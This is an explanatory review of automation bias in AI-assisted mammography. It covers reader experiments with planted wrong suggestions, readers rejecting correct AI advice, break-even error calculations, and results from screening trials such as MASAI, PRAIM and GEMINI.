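The clinical studies of CAD measured its average effect, but mostly could not show what radiologists did when the software was wrong. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a German experiment, returned to this question with AI. It reported that radiologists of every level of experience rated mammograms far less accurately when the suggestion they saw was wrong than when it was right. Later experiments with real AI tools mostly found smaller losses in accuracy, and some found that readers also reject good advice.

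### Ratings with planted errors

The 27 radiologists in Dratsch's experiment rated 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, a standard set of categories for reporting breast images. Category 1 means there is nothing to report, 2 is a benign finding, 3 is probably benign, 4 is suspicious and 5 is very likely cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. Pictures of the interface published by RSNA (2023) show that it also displayed a heatmap, a coloured overlay on the image, which could be switched off.

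Every suggestion for the first 10 mammograms was right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The researchers then deliberately gave wrong suggestions for 12 of the other 40. The table shows the share of mammograms each group rated correctly.

| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
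| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

On average, inexperienced radiologists correctly rated about 2 of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, while very experienced radiologists correctly rated between 5 and 6. The very experienced group had worked for more than 15 years on average.

These differences compare wrong suggestions with right ones, not with no suggestion, so they do not show how much harm the wrong suggestions did. If the inexperienced radiologists would have rated 70% of both sets correctly by themselves, right suggestions raised their score by about 10 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by 50. If their unaided score would have been lower, harm from wrong suggestions would account for less of the gap.

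A similar gap in the HTA trial mostly reflected cancers that were hard for both readers and software to detect. That explanation is less likely here because the researchers chose where to put the errors.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, cautions against applying Dratsch's figures directly to practice. The experimenters invented the advice and set its error rate at 12 in 40. Cancer is also much rarer in screening than it was in the experiment. The radiologists were choosing a category rather than deciding whether to recall a woman. Changing a rating from 2 to 1 counted as an error, but neither rating would lead to a recall. For this reason *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation with trainee radiologists, treats categories 1 and 2 as one answer and 4 and 5 as another.

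The effect may not depend on the advice coming from a computer. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Gaube's group in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labeled as AI advice. Wrong advice made doctors less accurate whichever label it had.

### Counting the decisions that AI changed

*AI can mislead radiologists*, a 2026 AuntMinnieEurope report, describes a study by Filippo Pesapane's group in Milan in which six breast radiologists each read 200 cases, half of them cancers, in three sessions at least a month apart. They read first without AI, then with a category suggested by a real AI model, and finally with the category and a heatmap. The researchers shifted 30% of the model's suggestions by one category without telling the radiologists.

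Each AI session included 360 readings with an altered suggestion. In half of them, radiologists saw the suggestion before deciding and followed it 36.1% of the time. In the other half, they decided first, then changed a correct decision to match the altered suggestion 33.9% of the time. With heatmaps, both rates were about half as high. On the unaltered suggestions, accuracy rose from 86.2% without AI to 90.1% with AI and heatmaps.

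The 33.9% is the more convincing measure of harm because it includes only decisions that were right before the radiologist saw the suggestion. Some of the 36.1% may have been mistakes the radiologists would have made anyway.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports an experiment in which eight pathologists diagnosed the same lung tissue samples with and without AI, four weeks apart. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and in 93 of these the pathologist using it gave the same wrong diagnosis. In 81 of the 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without AI. Only 12 had changed from a right answer to the AI's wrong one, so counting all 93 matches as automation bias would overstate it almost eightfold. Over the whole experiment, 477 diagnoses changed from wrong to right with AI.

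### Experiments with unaltered AI output

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used 758 Swedish screening cases, half of them from women who developed cancer within two years. Three radiologists double-read the cases with a consensus discussion, first without AI and six weeks later with Lunit's tool, which showed them a score for the case and marks that each had a score. A case counted as flagged by the AI if its score reached 40 out of 100, a threshold chosen in an earlier study to match the specificity of an average radiologist in ordinary screening.

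| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening, without AI | 61% | 98% |
| Experiment, without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Experiment, with AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% |

With AI, the radiologists missed 39 cancers they had recalled without it and recalled 16 they had missed without it, a net loss of 23. They also made 71 fewer false recalls. D-prime, which measures discrimination, rose from 1.33 to 1.75 and the criterion rose from −0.21 to 0.20, by the signal detection calculation used earlier. The stricter criterion explains why the radiologists missed more cancers even though their discrimination had improved.

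The change in criterion might be much smaller in a clinic. Without AI, the radiologists in the experiment recalled a third of the healthy women, whereas the original screening had recalled 2% of them. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues thought the radiologists had gradually realised that cancer was common in the set and started to recall more readily. The lack of earlier mammograms may also have contributed. The radiologists in the experiment therefore had many more unnecessary recalls to cancel when the AI gave a low score than radiologists in ordinary screening have.

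The first and second readers together changed 168 assessments from positive to negative and only 6 from negative to positive. Of those 168 cases, 57 were cancers. The radiologists usually kept a positive assessment when they had rated the finding as suspicious or worse, but the second reader reversed 48% of positive assessments of findings rated "probably benign". Reversals were also more common for subtle signs such as distortion than for microcalcifications. These patterns fit the idea, discussed earlier for CAD, that readers use the computer's output to resolve doubts.

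Two of the three radiologists were also authors of the paper, and the session with AI always came second. Taib and colleagues used the same order and the same company's software in their eye-tracking experiment. Their abstract gives the readers' sensitivity for the cancers the AI missed but not for the 26 it marked correctly, so it cannot show the net effect. Hall added that the readers had little experience using AI. They may have had little idea how often it misses a cancer, though more experience could equally have taught them to trust it.

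*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) compared advice from AI with advice from another radiologist. Four French radiologists were the second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. For each case, the second reader saw boxes drawn by a first reader, randomly chosen to be either an AI tool or one of five radiologists. Whether the second reader knew which was also random. Both kinds of first reader found about 84% of the cancers, but specificity was 71.5% for the AI and 84.5% for the radiologists.

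The table shows the second readers' decisions, counting each breast separately and combining AI and human first readers.

| First reader's decision | Number | Second reader right | Second reader wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the cancer | 316 | 303 | 13 |
| Missed the cancer | 52 | 20 | 32 |
| False alarm | 394 | 193 | 201 |
| Correctly found no cancer | 998 | 943 | 55 |

The second readers rarely rejected a correct finding and removed about half of the false alarms, but they detected only 38% of the cancers that the first reader had missed. For first opinions that were equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the opinion came from AI. Second readers corrected more errors when they knew whether the first reader was a person or a machine (19.1% compared with 13.6%).

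Sossavi and colleagues concluded that the second readers examined AI's opinions more critically. Part of the difference may come from the kinds of mistake the AI made. Many of its false alarms were on calcifications, and second readers rejected 63% of the false alarms on coarse benign calcifications but only 21% of those on benign masses. If the human first readers rarely marked coarse calcifications, their false alarms would have been harder to reject. The second readers had also seen a summary of the AI's common failures, unlike the radiologists in Dratsch's study, whose first ten suggestions were all correct. One of the authors worked for the company that made the tool.

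Despite closer scrutiny, final decisions were less accurate after an AI first reader (80.8%) than after a human one (85.0%), because the AI gave second readers more false alarms.

### Whether experience protects readers

In Dratsch's experiment, experience reduced the effect of wrong suggestions but did not remove it. The difference was clear for suggestions that were too high, which tend to cause needless recalls. On the researchers' measure of how far readers followed these suggestions, inexperienced radiologists scored 4.0, moderately experienced ones 2.4 and very experienced ones 1.2. These scores do not establish that experience also protects against suggestions that are too low, which can cause missed cancers.

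An experiment on brain scans found a similar pattern and, unlike Dratsch's comparison, included readings without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery. Without AI, the inexperienced readers judged harmless scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings, but with false AI marks on the same scans they did so in only 7. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

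Pesapane's results also suggest, though more weakly, that experience gives some protection. His two least experienced radiologists followed the altered suggestions they saw before deciding in 25 of 60 readings (41.7%), and the two most experienced did so in 18 of 60 (30.0%). This difference could easily be chance. In Al-Bazzaz's experiment, the second reader deferred to the AI more often than the first, but the paper is inconsistent about which of them had more experience.

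Although Taib's readers were experienced, they recalled far fewer of the cancers the AI missed when they used it than when they read without it. In an editorial quoted by Hall, the radiologist Paola Clauser contrasted this with their good judgement about false marks. One possible reason is that experienced readers can examine a false mark and reject it, but have nothing specific to examine when the AI misses a cancer. Taib's experiment had no inexperienced readers for comparison, and they might have done even worse. Its readers may also simply have become less willing to recall anyone.

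Less experienced readers may follow AI more because they are less confident in their own judgement. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* reported that the inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch's study were less confident in their ratings than the two more experienced groups. If the AI is more accurate than a trainee, the trainee has more reason than a specialist to follow it. The trainee may then benefit more from its correct advice but also be misled more by its errors.

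Some evidence suggests that less experienced or less specialised readers gain more from AI. *A Versatile Foundation Model for AI-enabled Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) reports an experiment in which six radiologists assigned BI-RADS categories. With AI, the average score across categories rose from 46% to 56% for radiologists with 6 to 10 years' experience, and from 51% to 55% for those with more than 10 years. With so few readers, this is only suggestive. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* (2026), also describes a study, published a week after Taib's, in which AI raised the cancer detection rate of general radiologists towards that of breast specialists.

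Experience may still protect readers, even though the DIRC researchers found that performance declined most with CAD among the most discriminating readers in the HTA trial. Dratsch's group sorted radiologists by experience, while the DIRC researchers scored readers on their sensitivity and specificity without prompts, and someone can read mammograms for 20 years without becoming especially good at it. The HTA readers were also all experienced, so the trial could not compare novices with experts.

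The two groups also measured loss differently. Dratsch's figures show how much worse radiologists did with wrong suggestions than with right ones. The DIRC figure shows how much worse the best six readers did on difficult cancers with CAD than without it, whether or not the software had marked those cancers. Readers who find more of the difficult cancers on their own have more correct decisions that CAD could change to wrong ones.

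Both findings could therefore be true. Experience may make readers less likely to follow a false mark, while among experienced readers, the best may lose more because they start with more correct decisions. The DIRC result may also be partly regression to the mean, so it is not strong evidence against Dratsch's finding. An experiment could test both ideas by recording each reader's years of experience, measuring their accuracy in one unaided session, and using a second unaided session as the baseline for AI's effect.

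### Good advice that readers reject

Large experiments on chest X-rays by Agarwal and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues (2024) found that the effect of AI varied considerably between radiologists. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a much smaller experiment, illustrates how much the effects can differ. Three radiologists read chest X-rays with boxes around the software's findings, then again without the boxes.

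| | Accuracy where the software was right, without and with boxes | Accuracy where it missed the finding, without and with boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 69.8%, 83.3% | 58.3%, 66.7% |
| Radiologist 2 | 82.3%, 99.0% | 66.7%, 16.7% |
| Radiologist 3 | 63.5%, 85.4% | 41.7%, 58.3% |

All three radiologists did better with correct boxes, but only the second did worse when the software missed a finding. That radiologist accepted 99% of the correct boxes, compared with 83% and 85% for the others, and was nearly perfect when the software was right. The percentages imply that only 12 images had missed findings, so the second radiologist's drop from 66.7% to 16.7% represents 6 images. Averaging the three radiologists' results would show a moderate loss that none of them had.

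The first and third radiologists avoided the second one's losses but rejected more correct boxes. Rejecting a correct box is also an error, because it can leave a cancer undiagnosed, as a missing mark can. In Sossavi's experiment, the second readers dismissed 13 cancers found by the first reader, which was the AI in all 13 cases. Most of the cancers were small masses or subtle asymmetries. Sossavi and colleagues suggested that the number of false alarms might have overloaded the readers, or that badly sized boxes had failed to draw their attention.

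A sensible reader could easily make this mistake. Suppose that one in five of the findings to which an AI tool gives a certain score is cancer. A reader who sees nothing wrong and dismisses them all will be right four times out of five, and may conclude that the AI is usually mistaken. Yet a programme that recalls nine women for every cancer it finds should recall all of these women, even though each finding is probably harmless. Feedback would make the reader's habit of dismissing such findings worse if the reader heard about false alarms more often than about missed cancers.

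Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, found a possible sign that radiologists under-use AI flags in real screening. Among women the consensus panel recalled, cancer was more common if AI had flagged the mammogram than if a radiologist had. The panel may have required stronger evidence to act on a flag from AI, in which case some of the AI flags it rejected may have deserved a recall. But the result concerns only recalled women. If AI had flagged more of the obvious cancers, that could have raised the cancer rate among recalled women with AI flags even if the panel treated both kinds of flag alike.

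Al-Bazzaz's radiologists may have followed the AI too much in some cases and too little in others. They lost 39 cancers when they used it, yet their d-prime was 1.75, below the AI's 2.25. Copying the AI's decisions would have led to fewer false recalls, but they would have found 69% of the cancers instead of 75%. Whether they under-used the AI therefore depends on how many false recalls a programme would accept to find another cancer.

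Trust in the AI is only one reason readers change their minds after seeing its output. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), trainee radiologists gave their reasons for changing a rating, which split fairly evenly between noticing a finding they had overlooked, trusting the AI more than their first judgement, and another reason or no clear one. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI. A reader who looks again and sees a lesion has used the advice well, even if they distrust the AI in general, so a blanket warning against following it could discourage useful changes as well as harmful ones.

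### The error rate at which the benefit disappears

Whether AI helps overall depends on how much readers gain when it is right, how much they lose when it is wrong, and how often it is wrong. Let G be the gain in accuracy on cases with correct output, L the loss on cases with wrong output, and e the share of cases on which the output is wrong. The net change is:

Net change = (1 − e) × G − e × L

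This is zero when:

e = G / (G + L)

In Pesapane's experiment, AI with heatmaps raised accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on cases where the AI's suggestion was unaltered. In the same session, radiologists who had already made a correct decision changed it to match an altered suggestion 17.2% of the time. If 3.9 is the gain from a correct suggestion (G) and 17.2 is the loss from a wrong one (L), the benefit disappears at an error rate of 3.9 / 21.1, or about 18%. If 10% of suggestions are wrong, accuracy rises by 0.9 × 3.9 − 0.1 × 17.2, or 1.8 points. At the 30% error rate used in the experiment, it falls by 2.4 points.

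This estimate is rough because the AI must have made some mistakes on the unaltered cases too, so 18% is the rate of added errors. Without heatmaps, the radiologists changed 33.9% of decisions to match an altered suggestion. If the gain had still been 3.9 points, the break-even rate would have been only 10%.

The table applies the same formula to other experiments. The last two rows come from *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), in which participants from radiography, including students, judged images before and after seeing an AI decision and heatmaps. The two CAD rows use sensitivity, and the others use overall accuracy.

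| Experiment | Gain when right | Loss when wrong | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taplin, CAD | 0.4 | 7.3 | 5% |
| Pesapane's group, AI with heatmaps | 3.9 | 17.2 | 18% |
| HTA trial, CAD | 1.6 | 2.3 | 41% |
| Radiography study, students | 13.0 | 9.6 | 58% |
| Radiography study, all participants | 13.4 | 4.8 | 74% |

The rates range from 5% to 74%, too widely to give a general rule for how accurate an AI tool must be. The rate for Taplin's experiment is low because radiologists already recognised most of the correctly marked cancers, so the marks helped very little. In the radiography study, correct output helped people so much that the AI could have been wrong more often than right and still have been useful. This assumes they would have kept trusting it, which is unlikely.

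For screening sensitivity, the relevant error rate is the share of cancers the AI gets wrong, not the share of all cases. Among 1,000 women, 8 of whom have cancer, a tool that never flagged anyone would miss every cancer but be wrong in only 0.8% of cases, well below every rate in the table. The AI in Al-Bazzaz's experiment missed 31% of the cancers, and the one in Sossavi's missed about 16%. Some of the 31% may have been invisible at screening, and an AI's error cannot make a reader miss a cancer that the reader would not have seen anyway.

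The formula also treats G and L as fixed, although both probably depend on e. Readers have good reason to trust a tool that is seldom wrong, and that trust should increase both the gain from its correct output and the loss from each remaining error. Halving an AI's error rate could therefore reduce the harm by less than half. To test this, researchers would need to give comparable groups of readers the same tool at several error rates, with enough practice beforehand for the readers to learn how far to trust it.

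## Trials and national programmes of AI-supported screening

Since 2021, European researchers have tested AI in routine screening as well as in reader experiments. In the largest randomised trial so far, radiologists with AI support found 29% more cancers and did 44% fewer readings. The screening studies provide much less evidence than the experiments on how readers respond when the AI is wrong, because most of them measure only the combined performance of reader and software.

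### What readers see, and when

How a programme uses AI determines which kinds of over-reliance are possible. In triage, the AI scores each case before anyone reads it, and low-scoring cases go to only one reader. If readers can see the score, a low score may reassure them before they look at the images, and no second reader will check their decision.

AI can also replace one of the two readers. If the remaining reader does not see the AI's result, it cannot influence their judgement. It can still influence arbitration, because the people who settle a disagreement may know that one opinion came from software and could too easily defer to it or dismiss it.

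Another option is to keep both readers and show a warning only after a reader has called a case normal. The FDA approved CAD for use in a similar order. The warning cannot guide the first look at the images, but readers who expect a warning may look less carefully, as Du-Crow's volunteers did when they expected prompts.

### MASAI in Sweden

MASAI randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) described the procedure in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. In the AI group it ran as follows:

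1. The AI tool Transpara gave each case a score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of cases received each score.
2. Cases scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and cases scoring 10 went to two.
3. The radiologist could see the score in the worklist and on the screen, but first read the images without any marks.
4. At the end of the reading, the radiologist switched on the marks, which were available for cases scoring 8 or more. Each mark had its own score.
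5. The radiologist recalled the woman, cleared her, or referred the case to a meeting of two radiologists.

The MASAI researchers told radiologists to recall every woman in the top 1% of AI scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. About 530 women had scores this high, and radiologists recalled 1,110 women in the group altogether. This instruction to defer to the AI on the highest scores differed from the instructions of CAD's makers, who had told radiologists not to let prompts affect their judgement.

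The table combines Hernström's results with those of Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), who reported the trial's main outcome in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

| | AI-supported screening | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
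| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Invasive cancers | 270 | 217 |
| In situ cancers | 68 | 45 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women found a smaller gain in detection, which narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). In the full trial, the gain was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). AI support led to 83 more recalls and 76 more cancers detected, so false alarms hardly increased. Fenton's 2007 study of CAD found roughly 600 extra recalls for each extra cancer.

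Most of the additional cancers were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Hernström and colleagues also found no increase in low-grade in situ cancer, the kind most likely to be harmless. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reported that sensitivity rose even in women with extremely dense breasts, from 60% to 71.1%.

The result for interval cancers is more modest. MASAI was designed to show that AI support did not raise their rate by more than 20%. The rate ratio was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the upper limit was just below the permitted 1.20. The data are compatible with anything from a reduction of about a third to an increase of almost a fifth. The AI group had fewer large and aggressive interval cancers, but Gommers and colleagues presented those counts as descriptive only.

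The published rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. AI support found 76 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer interval cancers followed. Both differences are subject to chance, but if they are roughly right, most of the extra cancers would not have caused symptoms within two years. Some would have been found at the next screen, when they might have been harder to treat, and some might never have caused harm.

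This also affects how to interpret the rise in sensitivity. Trials calculate sensitivity by dividing the number of cancers found at screening by the sum of screen-detected and interval cancers. If AI support had found the same 338 cancers but prevented no interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen to 338 out of 431, or 78.4%. That accounts for about two-thirds of the gain from 73.8% to 80.5%. Results from the women's next screening round would help show how many of the extra cancers radiologists had simply found earlier.

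MASAI tested a package that included triage, visible scores, marks and the instruction about the top 1%, so it cannot show how much each part contributed or how the same tool would perform without that instruction.

### PRAIM in Germany

PRAIM was larger than MASAI but did not assign women at random. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports its results for 461,818 women screened at 12 German sites. Two of the 119 participating radiologists read each woman's mammograms, and each chose, case by case, whether to use a viewer with an AI tool made by Vara, a company that employed some of the researchers.

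The tool tagged the least suspicious cases, a little over half of the total, as "normal" in the worklist, so a radiologist could see the tag before opening the images. It gave no advance notice for the most suspicious 1.5%. If the radiologist judged one of these cases normal, an alert called the safety net appeared with the suspicious area outlined, and the radiologist had to accept or reject the alert.

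A case counted in the AI group if at least one of its two readers had submitted the report in the AI viewer. The researchers learned during the study that some radiologists used this viewer for cases tagged normal and then switched to their usual software for the rest. They switched partly because the AI viewer at first had no tool for enlarging all four images together and because annotations did not transfer well between programs. This switching put more of the cancers in the control group, which would make AI look worse at finding them.

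To correct for this, Eisemann and colleagues estimated the probability that each case would be read with AI, given which radiologists read it and whether it had a normal tag. They then used overlap weighting, which weights each case read with AI by its probability of being read without it, and vice versa. If two radiologists used AI for 90% of their normal-tagged cases, each case read with AI would get a weight of 0.1 and each case read without it a weight of 0.9, so both groups would contribute equally. The method gives most weight to radiologists who sometimes used AI and sometimes didn't, and almost none to those who always or never used it.

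| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After adjustment, detection was 17.6% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recalls were 16% higher with AI in the raw data, but after adjustment they were 2.5% lower and not significantly different.

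The researchers ran many checks, including further adjustments for age, breast density and screening round, and the estimate barely changed. They also tested for remaining bias with a placebo analysis, which should show no effect if the method is sound. The difference was 0.8%, which they took as a sign that no bias remained. But the confidence interval ran from a 9.9% decrease to an 11.6% increase, so the test could have missed a bias half as large as the estimated effect.

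PRAIM's main adjustment separated cases tagged normal from all the others, but some of the others were far more suspicious than the rest. Among the others, 3.7% in the AI group and 3.3% in the control group were suspicious enough to trigger the safety net. Unless differences between radiologists explain this, the AI group had slightly more of the cases most likely to be cancer, which would exaggerate AI's benefit. PRAIM supports MASAI's finding of higher detection, but it is weaker evidence for the size of the gain.

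More than half of the extra cancers found with AI in PRAIM were ductal carcinoma in situ, which rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women screened. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance. In MASAI, less than a third of the extra cancers were in situ. Diagnoses of in situ cancer had also risen with the older CAD, and it is still unclear how many women benefit from these diagnoses.

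### Studies with one human reader

An earlier Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, tested AI as a replacement for one reader. Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms without seeing the AI's result, and cases with a high AI score went to a consensus discussion even if neither radiologist had selected them, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains. The researchers could compare pairs of readers on the same women, much as CADET II had done with CAD. In results published in 2023, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers (confidence interval 0% to 9%) than two radiologists, with 4% fewer recalls. Because the radiologists were blinded, the study could not test whether AI influences a reader's first judgement.

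AI-STREAM, a prospective study in South Korea, gave radiologists the AI's output. South Korean screening uses a single reader, who in this study recorded one decision without AI and then another with it. The radiologists found more cancers with AI and did not recall significantly more women. But Freer and Ulissey used the same sequential design for CAD, and it may overstate AI's benefit for the same reasons.

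### Cases that only the AI flagged

In PRAIM, a safety net alerted radiologists when AI flagged a case they had judged normal. They saw 2,233 of these alerts and changed their assessment in 1,077 cases (48%). In Aberdeen, de Vries, Lip and colleagues tested a similar check in the GEMINI study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026). Two people first read each case without AI. If they had not recalled the woman but the AI recommended recall, two or three readers reviewed the case again with the AI's marks.

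| | PRAIM | GEMINI |
|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed after an AI warning | 2,233 | 1,345 |
| Share of all cases in the AI group | 0.9% | 12.4% |
| Women recalled | 541 | 55 |
| Cancers found | 204 | 11 |
| Warnings per cancer found | 11 | 122 |

The AI used in Scotland was set to flag about 14 times as large a share of cases as the German one, and it flagged them only after both human readers had finished, so a much smaller share of its warnings was likely to be right. The Scottish readers were therefore not necessarily more sceptical than the German ones. The German alerts were much more informative than the marks of older CAD, fewer than 1 in 100 of which pointed to a cancer.

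Eisemann and colleagues may have overstated the benefit when they wrote that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. An alert appeared when one reader had called a case normal, and the other reader might have flagged it independently. GEMINI's 11 cancers are clearer additions, because routine double reading was already complete. They raised detection by 10.4%, and four of them had already been through arbitration.

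The Aberdeen readers dismissed 1,290 of the 1,345 warnings. In 54% of the dismissed cases, comparison with earlier mammograms showed no notable change, and in 30% the marked area looked benign. The readers spent 30 seconds or less on 63% of the reviews and recalled fewer than 1% of those women. When a review lasted more than two minutes, they recalled almost a third. An obviously harmless mark takes little time to reject, so the short reviews do not show that the readers were careless. De Vries and colleagues do not yet have the three years of follow-up needed to learn how many of the women whose warnings were dismissed had cancer.

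In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested Google's AI tool on old mammograms from 45,602 women at two London screening centres. They replaced the original second reader's decision with the AI's. Pairs drawn from 22 readers then arbitrated the cases that each centre's rules would have sent to arbitration, with and without the AI. Because the mammograms were old, the researchers knew which women had cancer found at that screen, between screens, or at the next screen three years later.

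The table shows the share of cancers flagged by at least one of the two initial readers, and the share recalled after arbitration.

| Cancers | Two people, before and after arbitration | One person and AI, before and after arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| Found at that screen | 100%, 92.6% | 99.1%, 92.3% |
| Interval cancers | 15.4%, 5.9% | 32.4%, 8.8% |
| Found at the next screen | 12.8%, 5.5% | 34.0%, 8.1% |

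The last two rows cover 371 women. Together, the person and the AI flagged about 124 of them, compared with 51 for two people. After arbitration, the totals were 31 and 21. Most of the AI's advantage in finding cancers early had disappeared, and overall detection did not differ significantly.

The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women with cancer, 80 of whom were diagnosed between screens or at the next one. Recalling these women might not have led to all their cancers being found, because the AI had often marked the wrong place. Experts had recorded the cancer's location for 84 of the women. The AI had not located the cancer correctly in 36 of them, had marked both the cancer and other places in 20, and had marked only the cancer in 24. The other four had more than one cancer, and the AI had found one in each.

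The arbitrators declined to recall 2,400 women whom the AI had flagged. Of these, 93 (about 1 in 26) had cancer then or within the follow-up period, and 2,307 did not. By the same definition, about 1 in 5 of the women recalled in the AI arrangement had cancer. Recalling everyone the AI flagged would have found more cancers, but with many more false alarms for each additional cancer than the programme normally accepts. The arbitrators' judgement was reasonable overall, although better marks from the AI might have led them to recall some of the 93 women with cancer.

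Warren and colleagues found that the AI made more than twice as many false marks on the overruled cancers as on cancers in general, and suggested that the false marks had distracted readers. Three-quarters of the overruled cases also had earlier mammograms, which the readers could consult but the AI did not use. In a survey of 21 readers, 15 said they "somewhat trusted" the tool, the second-lowest of five options. More than half thought it unreliable because it flagged too many calcifications, and the same number cited cases with earlier images as a reason.

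*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a companion study of 115,973 mammograms from five NHS services, shows why it matters to use real arbitrators. The AI's sensitivity was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first reader, and it flagged a quarter of the interval cancers. When the researchers simulated replacing the second reader with AI, detection rose by 17.7%. In Warren's experiment, where people made the final decisions, detection rose only from 7.6 to 7.8 per 1,000. The two studies used different sets of women, so their results are not directly comparable. However, the simulated result depends on assumptions about how arbitrators will respond to AI, and optimistic assumptions can account for most of the simulated benefit.

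Replacing a reader also shifted some of the work to arbitration. At the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, arbitrations rose from 891 to 2,158. Warren and colleagues estimated that total reading time would still fall by 36% there and by 44% at the other centre if an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading.

### How triage changes the cases a reader meets

Triage sorts cancers into a small group of cases and leaves very few in the rest. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a retrospective study of Norwegian screening, the version of Transpara used in MASAI assigned the top score of 10 to 87.1% of cancers found at screening and 45.0% of interval cancers.

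In the earlier example, 8 of 1,000 women have cancer. The 6 cancers the reader recalled are treated here as screen-detected, and the 2 missed ones as interval cancers. If a tenth of cases score 10, that group of 100 women would include about 6 of the cancers, or 1 woman in 16. The other 900 would include about 2, or 1 in 480. The rate among all 1,000 women, before triage, was 1 in 125.

The German figures are more extreme, with radiologists finding 20 cancers among the 154,891 cases tagged normal in the AI group, or 1 in about 7,700. Vara's viewer could also list these cases together so that a radiologist could read them one after another. A radiologist who read 5,000 of them a year would find a cancer on average every 18 months. The median reading time was 16 seconds for cases tagged normal, compared with 30 seconds for cases with neither a tag nor an alert.

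The lowest prevalence tested in the experiments described earlier was 1 target in 100 images, and volunteers missed 30% of targets at that rate. Readers of low-scoring cases know that cancers are far rarer than that, and in MASAI they have no second reader. The same effect may help with high-scoring cases, because radiologists who expect cancer in 1 case out of 16 will probably search for longer and recall more readily. Some of the extra cancers in MASAI could therefore have been found because of the score, even if the marks had no influence.

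Missing more of the cancers in the low-scoring group might be acceptable if that group contains very few. PRAIM's researchers calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the normal-tagged cases. Detection would have been 16.7% higher than without AI, rather than 17.6%, and recalls would have fallen by 15%. But the calculation counts only cancers that radiologists found. Interval cancers among the normal-tagged cases were not yet known, and these would show how many cancers both the AI and the radiologists had missed.

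### Why a better average can conceal over-reliance

A trial can find more cancers with AI even if readers regularly follow its mistakes. In MASAI, sensitivity rose by 6.7 percentage points. Suppose the AI gave too low a score to a quarter of the cancers, which is roughly what the Norwegian figures imply. The same overall rise could then come from no change in sensitivity for those cancers and a gain of 8.9 points for the rest, or from a loss of 10 points for those cancers and a gain of 12.3 for the rest.

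MASAI's published results cannot distinguish between them. The researchers did not run the AI on the control group's mammograms, so nobody knows which of those cancers would have received low scores. They could run it on the stored images and compare how often each group's radiologists found the low-scoring cancers. Even then, if the AI group's radiologists found them less often, the cause could be over-reliance or having one reader instead of two.

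PRAIM allows a rough comparison because its AI assessed every case in both groups. Among cases the AI tagged as normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 with AI support and 25 in 107,164 without it. At the control group's rate, they would have found about 36 in the AI group. The shortfall of 16 is consistent with the tag making radiologists less careful, but it could also be chance (p is about 0.06 by a simple test).

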